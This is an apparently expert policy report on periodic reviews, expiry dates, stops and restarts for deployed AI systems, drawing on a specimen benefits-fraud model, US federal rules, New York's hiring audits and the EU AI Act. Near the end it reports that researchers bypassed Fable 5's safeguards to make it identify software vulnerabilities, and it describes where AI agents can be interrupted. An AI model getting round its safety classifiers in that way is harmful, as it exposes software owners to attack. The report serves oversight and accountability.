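Under LOLER, an employer must keep the report of a periodic examination until the next one arrives or for two years, whichever is longer. HSE suggests keeping reports longer if they would help a business spot repeated defects or trends. Two years is too short for an AI system's records. The errors in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, went unnoticed from 2018 to 2025, and an organisation with a two-year rule would have thrown away its early records long before anyone found the errors. Reviewers also need the launch record to compare the present model with the one the agency first approved.

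California's rule is better suited to software. A business must keep every version of an assessment until the use ends or until five years after it completed the assessment, whichever is later. The benefits agency could keep its records for five years after it retires the model, since claimants may challenge old decisions after the model is gone. Quarterly reviews would produce four documents a year. The agency should also keep the case numbers of the sampled claims and the checkers' findings, because nobody could recheck the figure of 56 without them.

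HSE also advises employers to protect electronic records from unauthorised alteration. If the agency finds a mistake in a record the official has signed, it should add a dated correction and leave the original text in place.

California businesses must produce their full assessments within 30 days if the regulator or the state's attorney general asks for them. A business must also send the regulator a summary for each year in which it carries out assessments, and a senior executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The summary covers the number of assessments and the kinds of data involved, but not the findings, so the regulator has to request the full assessments to learn about any problem. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that were already under way, according to Morgan Lewis.

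OMB requires more publication, though only of some documents. Each federal agency must publish a summary, with reasons, of every waiver from the minimum safeguards and every decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. An agency with no such waivers or decisions must announce that too, so the public can distinguish it from one that forgot to publish them.

A public benefits agency could reasonably publish most of the specimen record, including the criteria, the results, the decision and the date of the next review. It would have good reason to withhold the score at which the model puts a claim on hold, since fraudsters could use it, and figures for groups so small that a reader could identify someone. It should mark each omission. Claimants have the most use for the results, because someone whose payment is three weeks late might learn that the model was wrong about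 7% of self-employed people that quarter and ask the agency to recheck the claim.

### Legal exposure

Lawyers may object that a candid record gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The agency's specimen record would be awkward in court because it shows that the model wrongly held 126 claims from self-employed people in one quarter, and that the agency failed to provide a second reader it had promised by 31 August. If the errors were spread evenly across the quarter, 42 of those wrongful holds came in September, after the deadline. The lawyers' concern has some basis, since the National Law Review suggests that California's long retention period reflects the possible use of assessments in later enforcement or litigation.

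The claims database would contain much of the same evidence anyway. A claimant's lawyer could have an expert count the wrongful holds, and the agency would then have to explain why it had never counted them itself. In the Grantech case, the missing examinations were part of the offence. That argument is weaker where no law requires a review, which is still the case for many AI systems.

Failing to act on a known fault is often the more serious legal risk. In September 2019 a lift in a block of flats in East London began to fall with its doors open, and crushed a 23-year-old man who was trying to get out. He eventually needed a liver transplant. The property manager, Nofax Enterprises, had failed to act after a third party identified defects in the lift. It pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined £40,000, according to HSE's *Property developer fined after man crushed by faulty lift*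 (2025). The lift would have been just as dangerous if the report of its defects had been vaguer, though the case might have been harder to prove.

The objection is strongest for an organisation that expects to find faults and leave them alone, since a good record will make its position worse. An organisation that acts on what it finds still faces some risk, because people can sue over harm from before the stop. But it can use the record to show when it learned of the fault and how quickly it responded. In the specimen, the agency stopped the automated holds six days after the evidence cut-off.

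A more practical worry is that reviewers who expect lawyers to read their work will write blandly. Keeping legal advice in a separate document helps. California's rules require a business to name the people who supplied information for an assessment and those who approved it, but exempt lawyers who gave legal advice. According to the National Law Review, the exemption preserves attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps such advice confidential. An agency might have its lawyers commission the entire review in the hope of keeping all of it confidential. If that worked, the caseworkers and the next panel, who have to find out whether anyone appointed the second reader, might not be able to read the review either.

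## What happens when a review is late or incomplete

In the specimen record, the review was due by 23 October 2026 and the deputy director signed the decision on the 20th. Suppose the panel's statistician had been ill that month and nobody had found a replacement. The model would have gone on wrongly holding about 3.5% of claims, and nobody would have known. By the January review, it would have wrongly held about 450 more claims than it would have at its launch rate of 2%.

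A lapse occurs when a system's review date passes without a completed review and a decision to continue. Its effect depends on the default, which is what happens to the system if nobody acts. If the default is that use continues until someone stops it, the lapse is an overdue item on somebody's list. If permission expires on a set date unless someone renews it, the system stops.

Expiry also gives people who want to keep using a system a reason to contact the panel well before the review is due. If use continues by default, a head of claims who likes the model has no reason to chase a late review, and some reason to hope it never takes place.

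### Expiry in research on human subjects

In the United States, ethics approval for human research expires after a set period. A committee called an institutional review board sets the period according to the study's risk, with a limit of one year where continuing review applies. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees these boards, and its *Continuing Review Guidance* (2010) sets out what a board must do before the period ends.

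To renew its approval, the board must find that the study still meets every criterion for a first approval. For example, the researchers must have minimised the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. The board's handling of problem reports and change requests during the year doesn't count as continuing review, which requires the board to reassess the whole study.

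Except under a shorter procedure for some minimal-risk research, a majority of the board must attend, including at least one member whose main concerns are outside science. Renewal requires votes from a majority of those present, and the minutes record how many members voted for, against or abstained. A member with a conflict of interest can supply information but can't otherwise take part in the review.

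If a researcher's report doesn't match the approved plan, the board can renew approval for a short period, for example a month, and ask for an explanation. It can also renew on conditions, such as a change to the consent form, and the approval stays in force while the researcher meets them. Reviewers often have an incomplete file, and without these options they would have to either ignore the gap or shut the study down.

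If the board hasn't renewed its approval by the end date, the approval expires automatically. The regulations allow no grace period, whether the researcher sent the papers late or the board failed to meet. No new participants can join, and all research activity with people already enrolled must stop unless continuing is in their best interests, for instance because the treatment may be helping them. The researcher can make that judgement at first but should ask the board to confirm it as soon as possible.

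OHRP doesn't treat an expiry as a suspension or termination, so institutions don't have to report an isolated expiry, although they may have to report a pattern of late reviews. This is sensible, because people are probably more willing to let a stop happen if it doesn't involve accusing anyone.

After a lapse, the board can also approve the study for less than a year to keep the original anniversary date. The benefits agency should likewise keep its original schedule when a review is late. If it scheduled each quarterly review from the date of the last one, and every review was a month late, it would hold three reviews a year instead of four.

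Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Expiration of JHM IRB Approval* (2025) also treats a late board differently from a researcher who never applied. If the researcher applied in time and the board is late, the study lapses, but the board's chair can let enrolled participants continue briefly. If the researcher never applied, the hospital terminates the study in its system, and the researcher must submit a new application. The agency could likewise allow a few days' leeway when the panel is late, but require a new launch approval when the head of claims has withheld the evidence.

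The review is less strict than the deadline. OHRP advises boards to start from a "working presumption" that the research still meets the criteria, and to look for new information that would change that. This saves work and is reasonable for a study whose design the board examined closely a year earlier, but it would be a poor rule for the agency. The errors in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, had been there since its first day of use, so a reviewer looking only for new information would have missed them. The agency should adopt the expiry date but not the presumption.

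A 2018 revision of the federal rules ended continuing review for much low-risk research, so the Johns Hopkins policy covers only studies that still require it. An organisation with dozens of AI systems might reasonably exempt the minor ones too, but this would give anyone who wants to avoid a review a reason to label their system "low-risk".

The agency can treat incomplete reviews much as the boards do. If the panel has no result for a stop criterion, the senior official can't renew the permission, because nobody has shown that the model is acceptable. If something less important is missing, such as the provider's explanation of a minor update, the official can renew for 30 days and name the person who must supply it.

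### The federal deadline of April 2026

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025, gave US federal agencies 365 days to document that every high-impact use of AI followed minimum practices, including an impact assessment, staff training and a route of appeal. The deadline resembles an expiry date because agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that fell short. It was a single deadline, not a recurring review, but few other governments or companies have applied such a rule to hundreds of AI systems at once.

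Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses in federal agencies' 2025 inventories. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and reported their answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table adds updates from two later FedScoop articles, *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (July 2026) and *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (August 2026).

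| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Lists one high-impact use, which removes personal information from text |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short. Lists one high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
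| State | Said it had decommissioned nothing, but lists one former pilot as retired. Gives no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses. Waived independent review for a document search tool |
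| General Services Administration | Said it had terminated nothing. Its inventory gives no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services | Had published no update by FedScoop's April report |
| Homeland Security | Published an update in July. Retired three high-impact uses, reclassified others and moved one back to a pilot |
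| Justice | Had still published no update in August |

The deadline probably led some agencies, such as Labor and Veterans Affairs, to stop using some systems. But each agency judged its own compliance, and no system had a permission that expired on 3 April. So despite the memorandum's strong wording, systems kept running until someone stopped them.

At EPA, for example, an official had to decide whether to stop a non-compliant AI system. EPA's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) gave its chief AI officer the authority to terminate any such system. Six months later, the agency's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet the requirements, and a spokesperson promised "any necessary corrective actions".

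Immigration agents at Homeland Security were using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches photographs of faces against a database. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that the department was still working on the app's impact assessment. The department had filled in most of its safeguard fields by July, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened since April with uses that previously lacked this information. In January, the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had listed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed the requirements for any of them.

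Some agencies that published no inventory may still have put safeguards in place, since the memorandum required them to document their practices and be ready to report them to the Office of Management and Budget. Homeland Security was also in a partial government shutdown when the deadline passed. But under a true expiry rule, each agency would have needed a signed renewal for each system, which outsiders could have asked to see.

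### New York City's one-year audits

New York City's rule for hiring software is closer to a true expiry date. *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the city's rule on audits, adds that an employer may not "use or continue to use" a tool once the audit is more than a year old.

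The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The two conditions set no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a very low ratio as long as the audit is recent. Even when the audit expires, nobody has to make a decision about the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no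 such tool, thinks its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

New York City also had trouble identifying possible violations of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found this enforcement "ineffective". The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

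The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Applicants often didn't know AI was being used, so they were unlikely to complain. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff, but that isn't yet evidence that it has become more aggressive about hiring tools.

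The law may still have led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools in cases that no one counted. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using them altogether, even without enforcement.

An expiry date is much weaker without a complete list of the systems it applies to. An ethics board has a file on every study it approves, so it knows which approvals are about to run out. New York's enforcers, by contrast, first had to find out which employers used a tool.

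### Ways round an expiry date

An office that can't renew in time has several options easier than stopping the system. In the US government, the most popular seems to have been reclassifying the use as not high-impact, which exempts it from the minimum practices and so removes both the work and the deadline. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses in the 2025 inventories that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not.

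Of the more than 1,000 AI uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 32 lost their higher-risk label and eight gained one. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. At the Department of Health and Human Services, only two of nearly 450 uses are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. A tool that extracts data about the parents of children separated from them at the border had the higher-risk label in 2024 but has since lost it.

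Some of these changes may be correct. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning supplies the justification for the decision. That is a fair argument if the official does review them independently, but an official with 300 applications and a ranked list might read only the top ten.

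The Small Business Administration's inspector general disputed a similar judgement by managers there, who said a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans wasn't high-impact, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

An agency can test such an assertion by having three groups of caseworkers decide the same 200 claims, one group with the model's output and two without it. The two groups without the output will disagree on some claims. If the first group differs from them by clearly more than they differ from each other, the output is affecting decisions, however it is labelled. The agency doesn't need this test for the benefits model, because that model's output alone puts a claim on hold.

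A lower risk label should take effect only after the system has passed a review under the old label. Someone outside the office that runs the system should sign the reasons for the change, and the earlier entries should stay on file. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling entry in Homeland Security's inventory.

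Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few departments with one in use, and that was for a tool it had classed as not high-impact, which shouldn't have needed a waiver. To grant a waiver under the memorandum, a chief AI officer must determine in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

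Reclassifying a use requires less than a waiver does. An official sends the chief AI officer a written explanation, which the Office of Management and Budget can request. The agency must publish a summary with reasons, as it must for a waiver, but the chief AI officer needn't approve the change or certify it every year. Unsurprisingly, agencies used reclassification, the easier option. The benefits agency should publish its reasons for both and require the same signature. Its waivers should also expire at the next review, because the federal memorandum requires yearly certification but doesn't state that a waiver ends if the officer misses one.

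Extensions are harder to notice because they can apply to everyone at once. An earlier federal directive set a deadline of 1 December 2024, with requests for more time due by 15 October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. The 2025 memorandum replaced that directive, kept the practices largely the same, and gave agencies another year. This moved the deadline by sixteen months without anyone having to decide whether a particular system could safely wait.

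The agency should treat an extension as a short renewal. The senior official who would sign the full renewal should also sign the extension, after reading whatever evidence exists. That official should be able to grant only one extension per review, for at most 30 days. Three monthly extensions in a row would turn a quarterly review into a half-yearly one. For a fault that raises the wrongly-held rate from 2% to 3%, the longer interval would increase the average number of extra people affected from 250 to 400.

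An agency can also return a system to pilot status. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in and out where possible. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status and removed the information about its safeguards. An agency that processes claims could prevent this by barring any system that has handled real claims from becoming a pilot again. Any new pilot should have an end date and a maximum number of cases, perhaps 500 claims over eight weeks. If someone relabels a system as "retired" or "pre-deployment", the reviewers should check its logs for any output after the date of the change.

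Finally, a system may be missing from the inventory. The FBI's January inventory listed 50 AI uses, but in August its chief AI officer said the bureau had 139 approved uses. The bureau said additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, so much of the gap may be recent growth. Even so, a new system could run for most of a year before anyone outside learned of it. A better inventory would draw on purchase records and software logs as well as what managers choose to report. The EPA already collects some of its entries through its IT purchasing process.

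### When a lapse would hurt people

The strongest argument against automatic expiry is that it can stop a good system just because a review is late. Suppose again that a two-week stop delays 100 payments and that a delayed payment does as much harm as a wrongful hold. Suppose also that a fault starts once every two years and wrongly holds 100 extra claims a month. If every quarterly review were two weeks late without an expiry rule, each fault would wrongly hold about 25 more claims, an average of 12 or 13 a year. An expiry rule that caused even one accidental two-week stop a year would delay 100 payments, so it would do more harm than good.

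The result is different if reviews without an expiry rule would slip from quarterly to yearly. Each fault would then affect 450 more people, or 225 more a year, so expiry would be worth having even if it caused two accidental stops a year. Whether expiry is worthwhile therefore depends on how late reviews would be without it. Long delays seem realistic, since Homeland Security published its update more than three months after the federal deadline and Justice was at least four months late.

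The exception for people already enrolled in research is a good way to reduce the harm. The agency could similarly let caseworkers finish the claims already on hold while the model places no new holds. The head of claims could ask for a wider exception if a stop would hurt claimants, but the panel should confirm it within two working days and set an end date. Otherwise the person who most wants to keep the model would decide how long the exception lasts.

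Some systems have no enrolled participants. One tool that Homeland Security retired had helped the Coast Guard detect people in distress in the water, and nobody can say in advance who will need it. For such systems, the organisation should state in each approval what happens when it expires. For example, crews might keep using the tool's alerts but search as thoroughly as they would without them until someone renews the approval.

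Most accidental lapses are avoidable. OHRP recommends tracking systems and early notice to researchers, but warns that papers sent too far ahead may be out of date by the time the board meets. The agency could send a reminder 60 days before expiry and hold the review in the last 30 days. If the review finishes early, the due date for the next one would stay the same. The agency should also name a substitute for every panel member, so that one member's illness doesn't stop the model.

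## Carrying out a stop and deciding on a restart

In the specimen record, the deputy director ordered automated holds to stop at 17:00 on 20 October 2026. The agency then has to change the model's settings, screen the 330 or so new claims that still arrive every day, and give an answer to the people whose claims the model wrongly held over the summer. An agency that starts planning this work after the decision will probably leave the model running in the meantime.

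### Six forms of stop

A stop can range from slightly restricting a system to permanently shutting it down. The table lists the types of stop roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Form | What happens | Finding it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No new cases | The system takes on nothing new, but staff finish the cases it has already handled | The review is late or outcome data are missing, with no sign of harm |
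| Narrower use | The system stops for one group, office or task | One part fails a criterion, and the rest passes every criterion without it |
| Advice only | The system still gives scores, but a case changes only when a person acts | The automatic step does the harm, and staff reliably catch the system's mistakes |
| Full pause | The system affects no cases, old or new, until it meets set conditions | The system fails a main criterion, and a repair seems possible |
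| Withdrawal | The organisation removes the system, and any return needs a new launch approval | The fault lies in the design or training data, or repairs keep failing |
| Retirement | The organisation ends the use for good and dismantles the system | The purpose or legal basis has gone, or the fallback does the job better |

The order depends partly on the system. A ban on new cases would at first have little effect on a hospital tool that follows the same patients for months. The same ban is close to a full pause for the agency's model, because nearly all the agency's work is new claims.

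A milder form of stop should have to pass the stop criteria on its own figures, because officials will be tempted to pick the mildest form available. This is why the deputy director in the specimen rejected a stop limited to self-employed claimants. The "advice only" form needs particular care. At the agency, it would mean paying each claim on time unless a caseworker looked at the score and chose to hold the claim. If caseworkers simply followed the score, claimants would be no better off.

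### What must be ready before the review meets

The agency needs a technical means to stop the model, which holds claims that score 70 or more. If scores run from 0 to 100, IT staff can end all holds by raising the threshold to 101, and the model will keep recording scores for reviewers to study. They should rehearse this every year on a test copy, in case a threshold outside the normal range causes the claims software to hold every claim. To stop holds for only some groups of claimants, the agency needs a separate threshold for each group, which the provider has to build in advance.

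AI agents are harder to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to interrupt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these, and interrupting the agent at only one of them is not enough. If the model stops answering, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs and won't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

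A stopped system can also be dangerous. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, firefighters following railway instructions shut down the burning locomotive of a parked oil train in Quebec. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. The comparable danger at the agency is a queue of unscreened claims that nobody is assigned to pay.

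The agency also needs rights against the provider. The contract should let the agency pause the model without paying for claims it doesn't screen, keep the logs and earlier versions, and get help with a fault within a set number of days. The agency can't count on the law for these rights, since Perez found no legal instrument that obliges the companies sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it.

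The next item is a list of other systems that use the model's output. For example, the fraud team's software might count an earlier hold as a warning sign, and would still count it long after the model was turned off.

Finally, the agency should name the person who will carry out the stop, and a substitute. The voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, calls for organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating AI systems that stray from their intended use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats that step as a place for developers to add controls throughout a model's life. When anyone may stop a system, it can happen that nobody does. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps; he died ten days later. According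 to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although the stop button was marked.

### Staffing the fallback

The fallback is usually the most expensive item to prepare. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to screen a claim by hand, screening 10,000 claims a month takes 2,500 hours. That requires about 18 staff, each working 140 hours a month. Caseworkers already open about 1,000 held claims a month, which is the work of about two of those staff, so the agency has to find 16 more.

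Without enough screening staff, the agency cannot realistically stop the system. If it can find only six, the team of eight would screen 4,480 claims a month, and a two-week stop would leave about 2,760 people waiting. At an error rate of 3.5%, the model would wrongly hold 175 claims in the same two weeks. Any official would keep the model running, and would be right to, however clearly it had failed its criteria. The agency effectively ruled out a stop when it let the screening staff go.

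The agency has three cheaper fallbacks. First, it could pay every claim on time and check a random 1,000 a month, which needs no extra staff. But in the specimen audit, 104 of 1,600 claims were rightly held. At that rate, about 650 claims a month have a real problem, and random checks would catch only about 65 of them. The agency would then have to recover money from people who had spent it. Second, if the fault came with an update, the agency could return to an earlier version of the model, provided that version passes an audit. Third, it could screen by hand only the claims from people with no other income and let the rest wait. Perez similarly proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption.

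Staff also have to remember how to do the work. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, suggests asking whether staff could do the task competently today without the system. The agency could find out by having 20 named people each screen ten claims a month from scratch. That takes 50 hours in total and also gives the agency an error rate for its fallback.

### What EU law requires

Four provisions of the EU AI Act deal with stopping a high-risk system.

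| Article | Who acts | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | When designing the system | Let the people overseeing it interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state |
| 20(1) | Provider | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers |
| 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority |
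| 79(2) and (5) | National market surveillance authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and restrict or withdraw the system itself if the operator fails to act |

For the agency, Article 26(5) matters most. An error rate of 7% among self-employed claimants could well be a risk to fundamental rights, and the agency would then have to suspend the model even if its own criteria didn't require it. But the agency judges for itself whether it has reason to see a risk. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger" and notes that the deployer gets no independent way to find risks that the provider's instructions don't mention. A scheduled review partly fills this gap, since an official who has signed a record showing 7% can hardly deny having reason to see a risk.

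Article 79 lets an outside authority intervene, but the process is slow. In 15 working days, the agency's model would wrongly hold about 240 claims. No authority can use the Article 14 stop button, although a recall can include disabling a system's use. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence would justify a return to service, so the agency has to write its own restart conditions.

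Lawmakers have postponed Articles 14, 20 and 26, so for now the duty to stop has to come from the agency's own rules.

Other countries mostly require less. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, address a system in operation, while the others mostly suspend a service or its use. The count leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, on older activities that now involve AI, so it understates what regulators can do. For example, California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

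### Evidence from 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents using definitions fixed beforehand. For each, they recorded what had stopped the system, whether a stop would have been feasible and, if a feasible stop did not happen, what was missing. Perez settled disagreements by preset rules and personal review, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

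Nothing stopped the system in 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were automatic technical cutoffs, and companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest.

Every incident could have been stopped in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, a way to stop was available but no one used it. The other 632 lacked either the legal or institutional authority for a stop (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases). This split varied by type of harm, with authority missing in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of those involving physical harm.

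The 80% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general. A catalogue of harms will contain few successful stops, because a system that someone switches off in time rarely makes the news. The definition of a stop is also narrow. A shopping centre docked its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, but the incident counts as having no stop because the harm was already done.

The 506 cases of missing authority are weaker evidence than they look. The coding rules automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506. The two models gave the same feasibility answer in only about 60% of incidents, and when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where their answers matched, five needed changing. The contrast between economic and physical harm is large, but it also depends partly on the rule about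 platform content.

The study is still useful to the agency, whose model does economic harm and is easy to switch off. The 340 unused stops show that having the means to stop a system isn't enough, although the coders disagreed most about whether a stop was unused or absent.

### Saving the evidence and correcting past decisions

Before anyone repairs the model, the agency should save a copy of the version in use, its settings, its scores and the claims data behind them. The provider will want to install a fix quickly and may overwrite the only evidence of what went wrong. Few laws help preserve this evidence. Of the American proposals Perez reviewed, only the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model and its operating data during a stop.

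Saving the outputs is also an early step in the decommissioning protocol that Frimpong proposes. Later steps are to check records for contamination, reopen past decisions and name an officer responsible for what remains. The protocol is untested, and Frimpong concedes that organisations have little reason to document their own failures unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The agency's ministry could make this documentation a condition of any AI purchase.

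Under the specimen record, the head of claims must reopen all current holds, but this leaves out people whose cases are closed. At a wrongful-hold rate of 3.5%, the model wrongly held about 1,050 claims in the quarter. Caseworkers upheld four of the 50 wrongful holds planted to test them, and at the same rate they would have upheld about 84 of the real ones. Because the test was so small, the true number could be between about 25 and 200. Stopping the model doesn't return the money these people were entitled to and lost.

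The agency would have to reopen roughly 2,000 upheld holds to find them, which is about 500 hours of work. It should start with self-employed claimants and go back at least to the last review the model passed, or further if the errors are older. It should contact people itself instead of waiting for complaints. It should remove the wrongful holds from other databases. Otherwise the fraud team will keep treating them as warning signs, and the provider may train the next version on them.

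The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long correction can take. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims, with dual nationality as a risk factor. As Frimpong recounts, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. Officials' decisions caused much of this damage, so switching off the algorithm could not have repaired it.

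### Conditions for a restart

A restart condition states what someone must show before a stopped system may be used again. The deputy director should write the conditions into the stop decision, before the provider has a repair it wants accepted. Aviation regulators work similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again.

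During a full pause, the agency can run the repaired model in the background while caseworkers screen every claim without seeing its scores. At 10,000 claims a month, it would take about eight days to collect the 2,610 claims needed for a thorough audit. Collecting enough claims from self-employed people would take longer, because only about 600 of them apply each month. If the agency stopped the model because the model had no legal basis, the agency couldn't run this test either.

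As at any review, the upper limit on the model's error rate has to be below 3%. The agency should also limit the number of attempts, because a model with a true error rate of exactly 3% has a 5% chance of passing one audit by luck but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. After two failures, a pause should become a withdrawal.

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a recent example of a system restarted on the basis of evidence. The US government ordered the stop three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, and the stop did not result from a scheduled review. Fable 5 was the public version of a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected cyber-defenders.

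On 12 June an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nobody had built a reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals and switched both models off for everyone.

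The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard everywhere would halt nearly all new releases. The government never published the directive or a specific finding, so most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from Anthropic.

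Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

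The agency could copy the outside testing and the staged return. It might give the model one claim in ten for the first month, review the results, and keep the fallback staff until the model has passed. But blocking a reported technique is a narrow test, since attackers can look for others. Similarly, a provider that corrected only the 41 stored claims whose results had changed would have shown very little about how the model would handle the next 10,000, so the restart audit needs fresh claims.

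A repair can also replace one kind of error with another. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The agency's provider could reduce wrongful holds just by making the model hold fewer claims, but more claims with real problems would then get through. The restart conditions should therefore also set a limit on these missed claims, checked against what the caseworkers found by hand.

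If the model never meets the conditions, the agency should retire it properly. *Decommission*, in the Australian government's AI standard, covers the whole production system, partly to reduce the risk of unauthorised access or a data breach. The agency should therefore close the provider's accounts and cut off the income, tenancy and identity feeds, but keep the review records and saved evidence for claimants who challenge old decisions.

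## Recurring risk reviews at frontier AI companies

A company reviewing its models for catastrophic risk has to rely on test results, near misses and argument, because it can't count catastrophes the way a benefits agency can count its model's mistakes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

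### What a Risk Report covers

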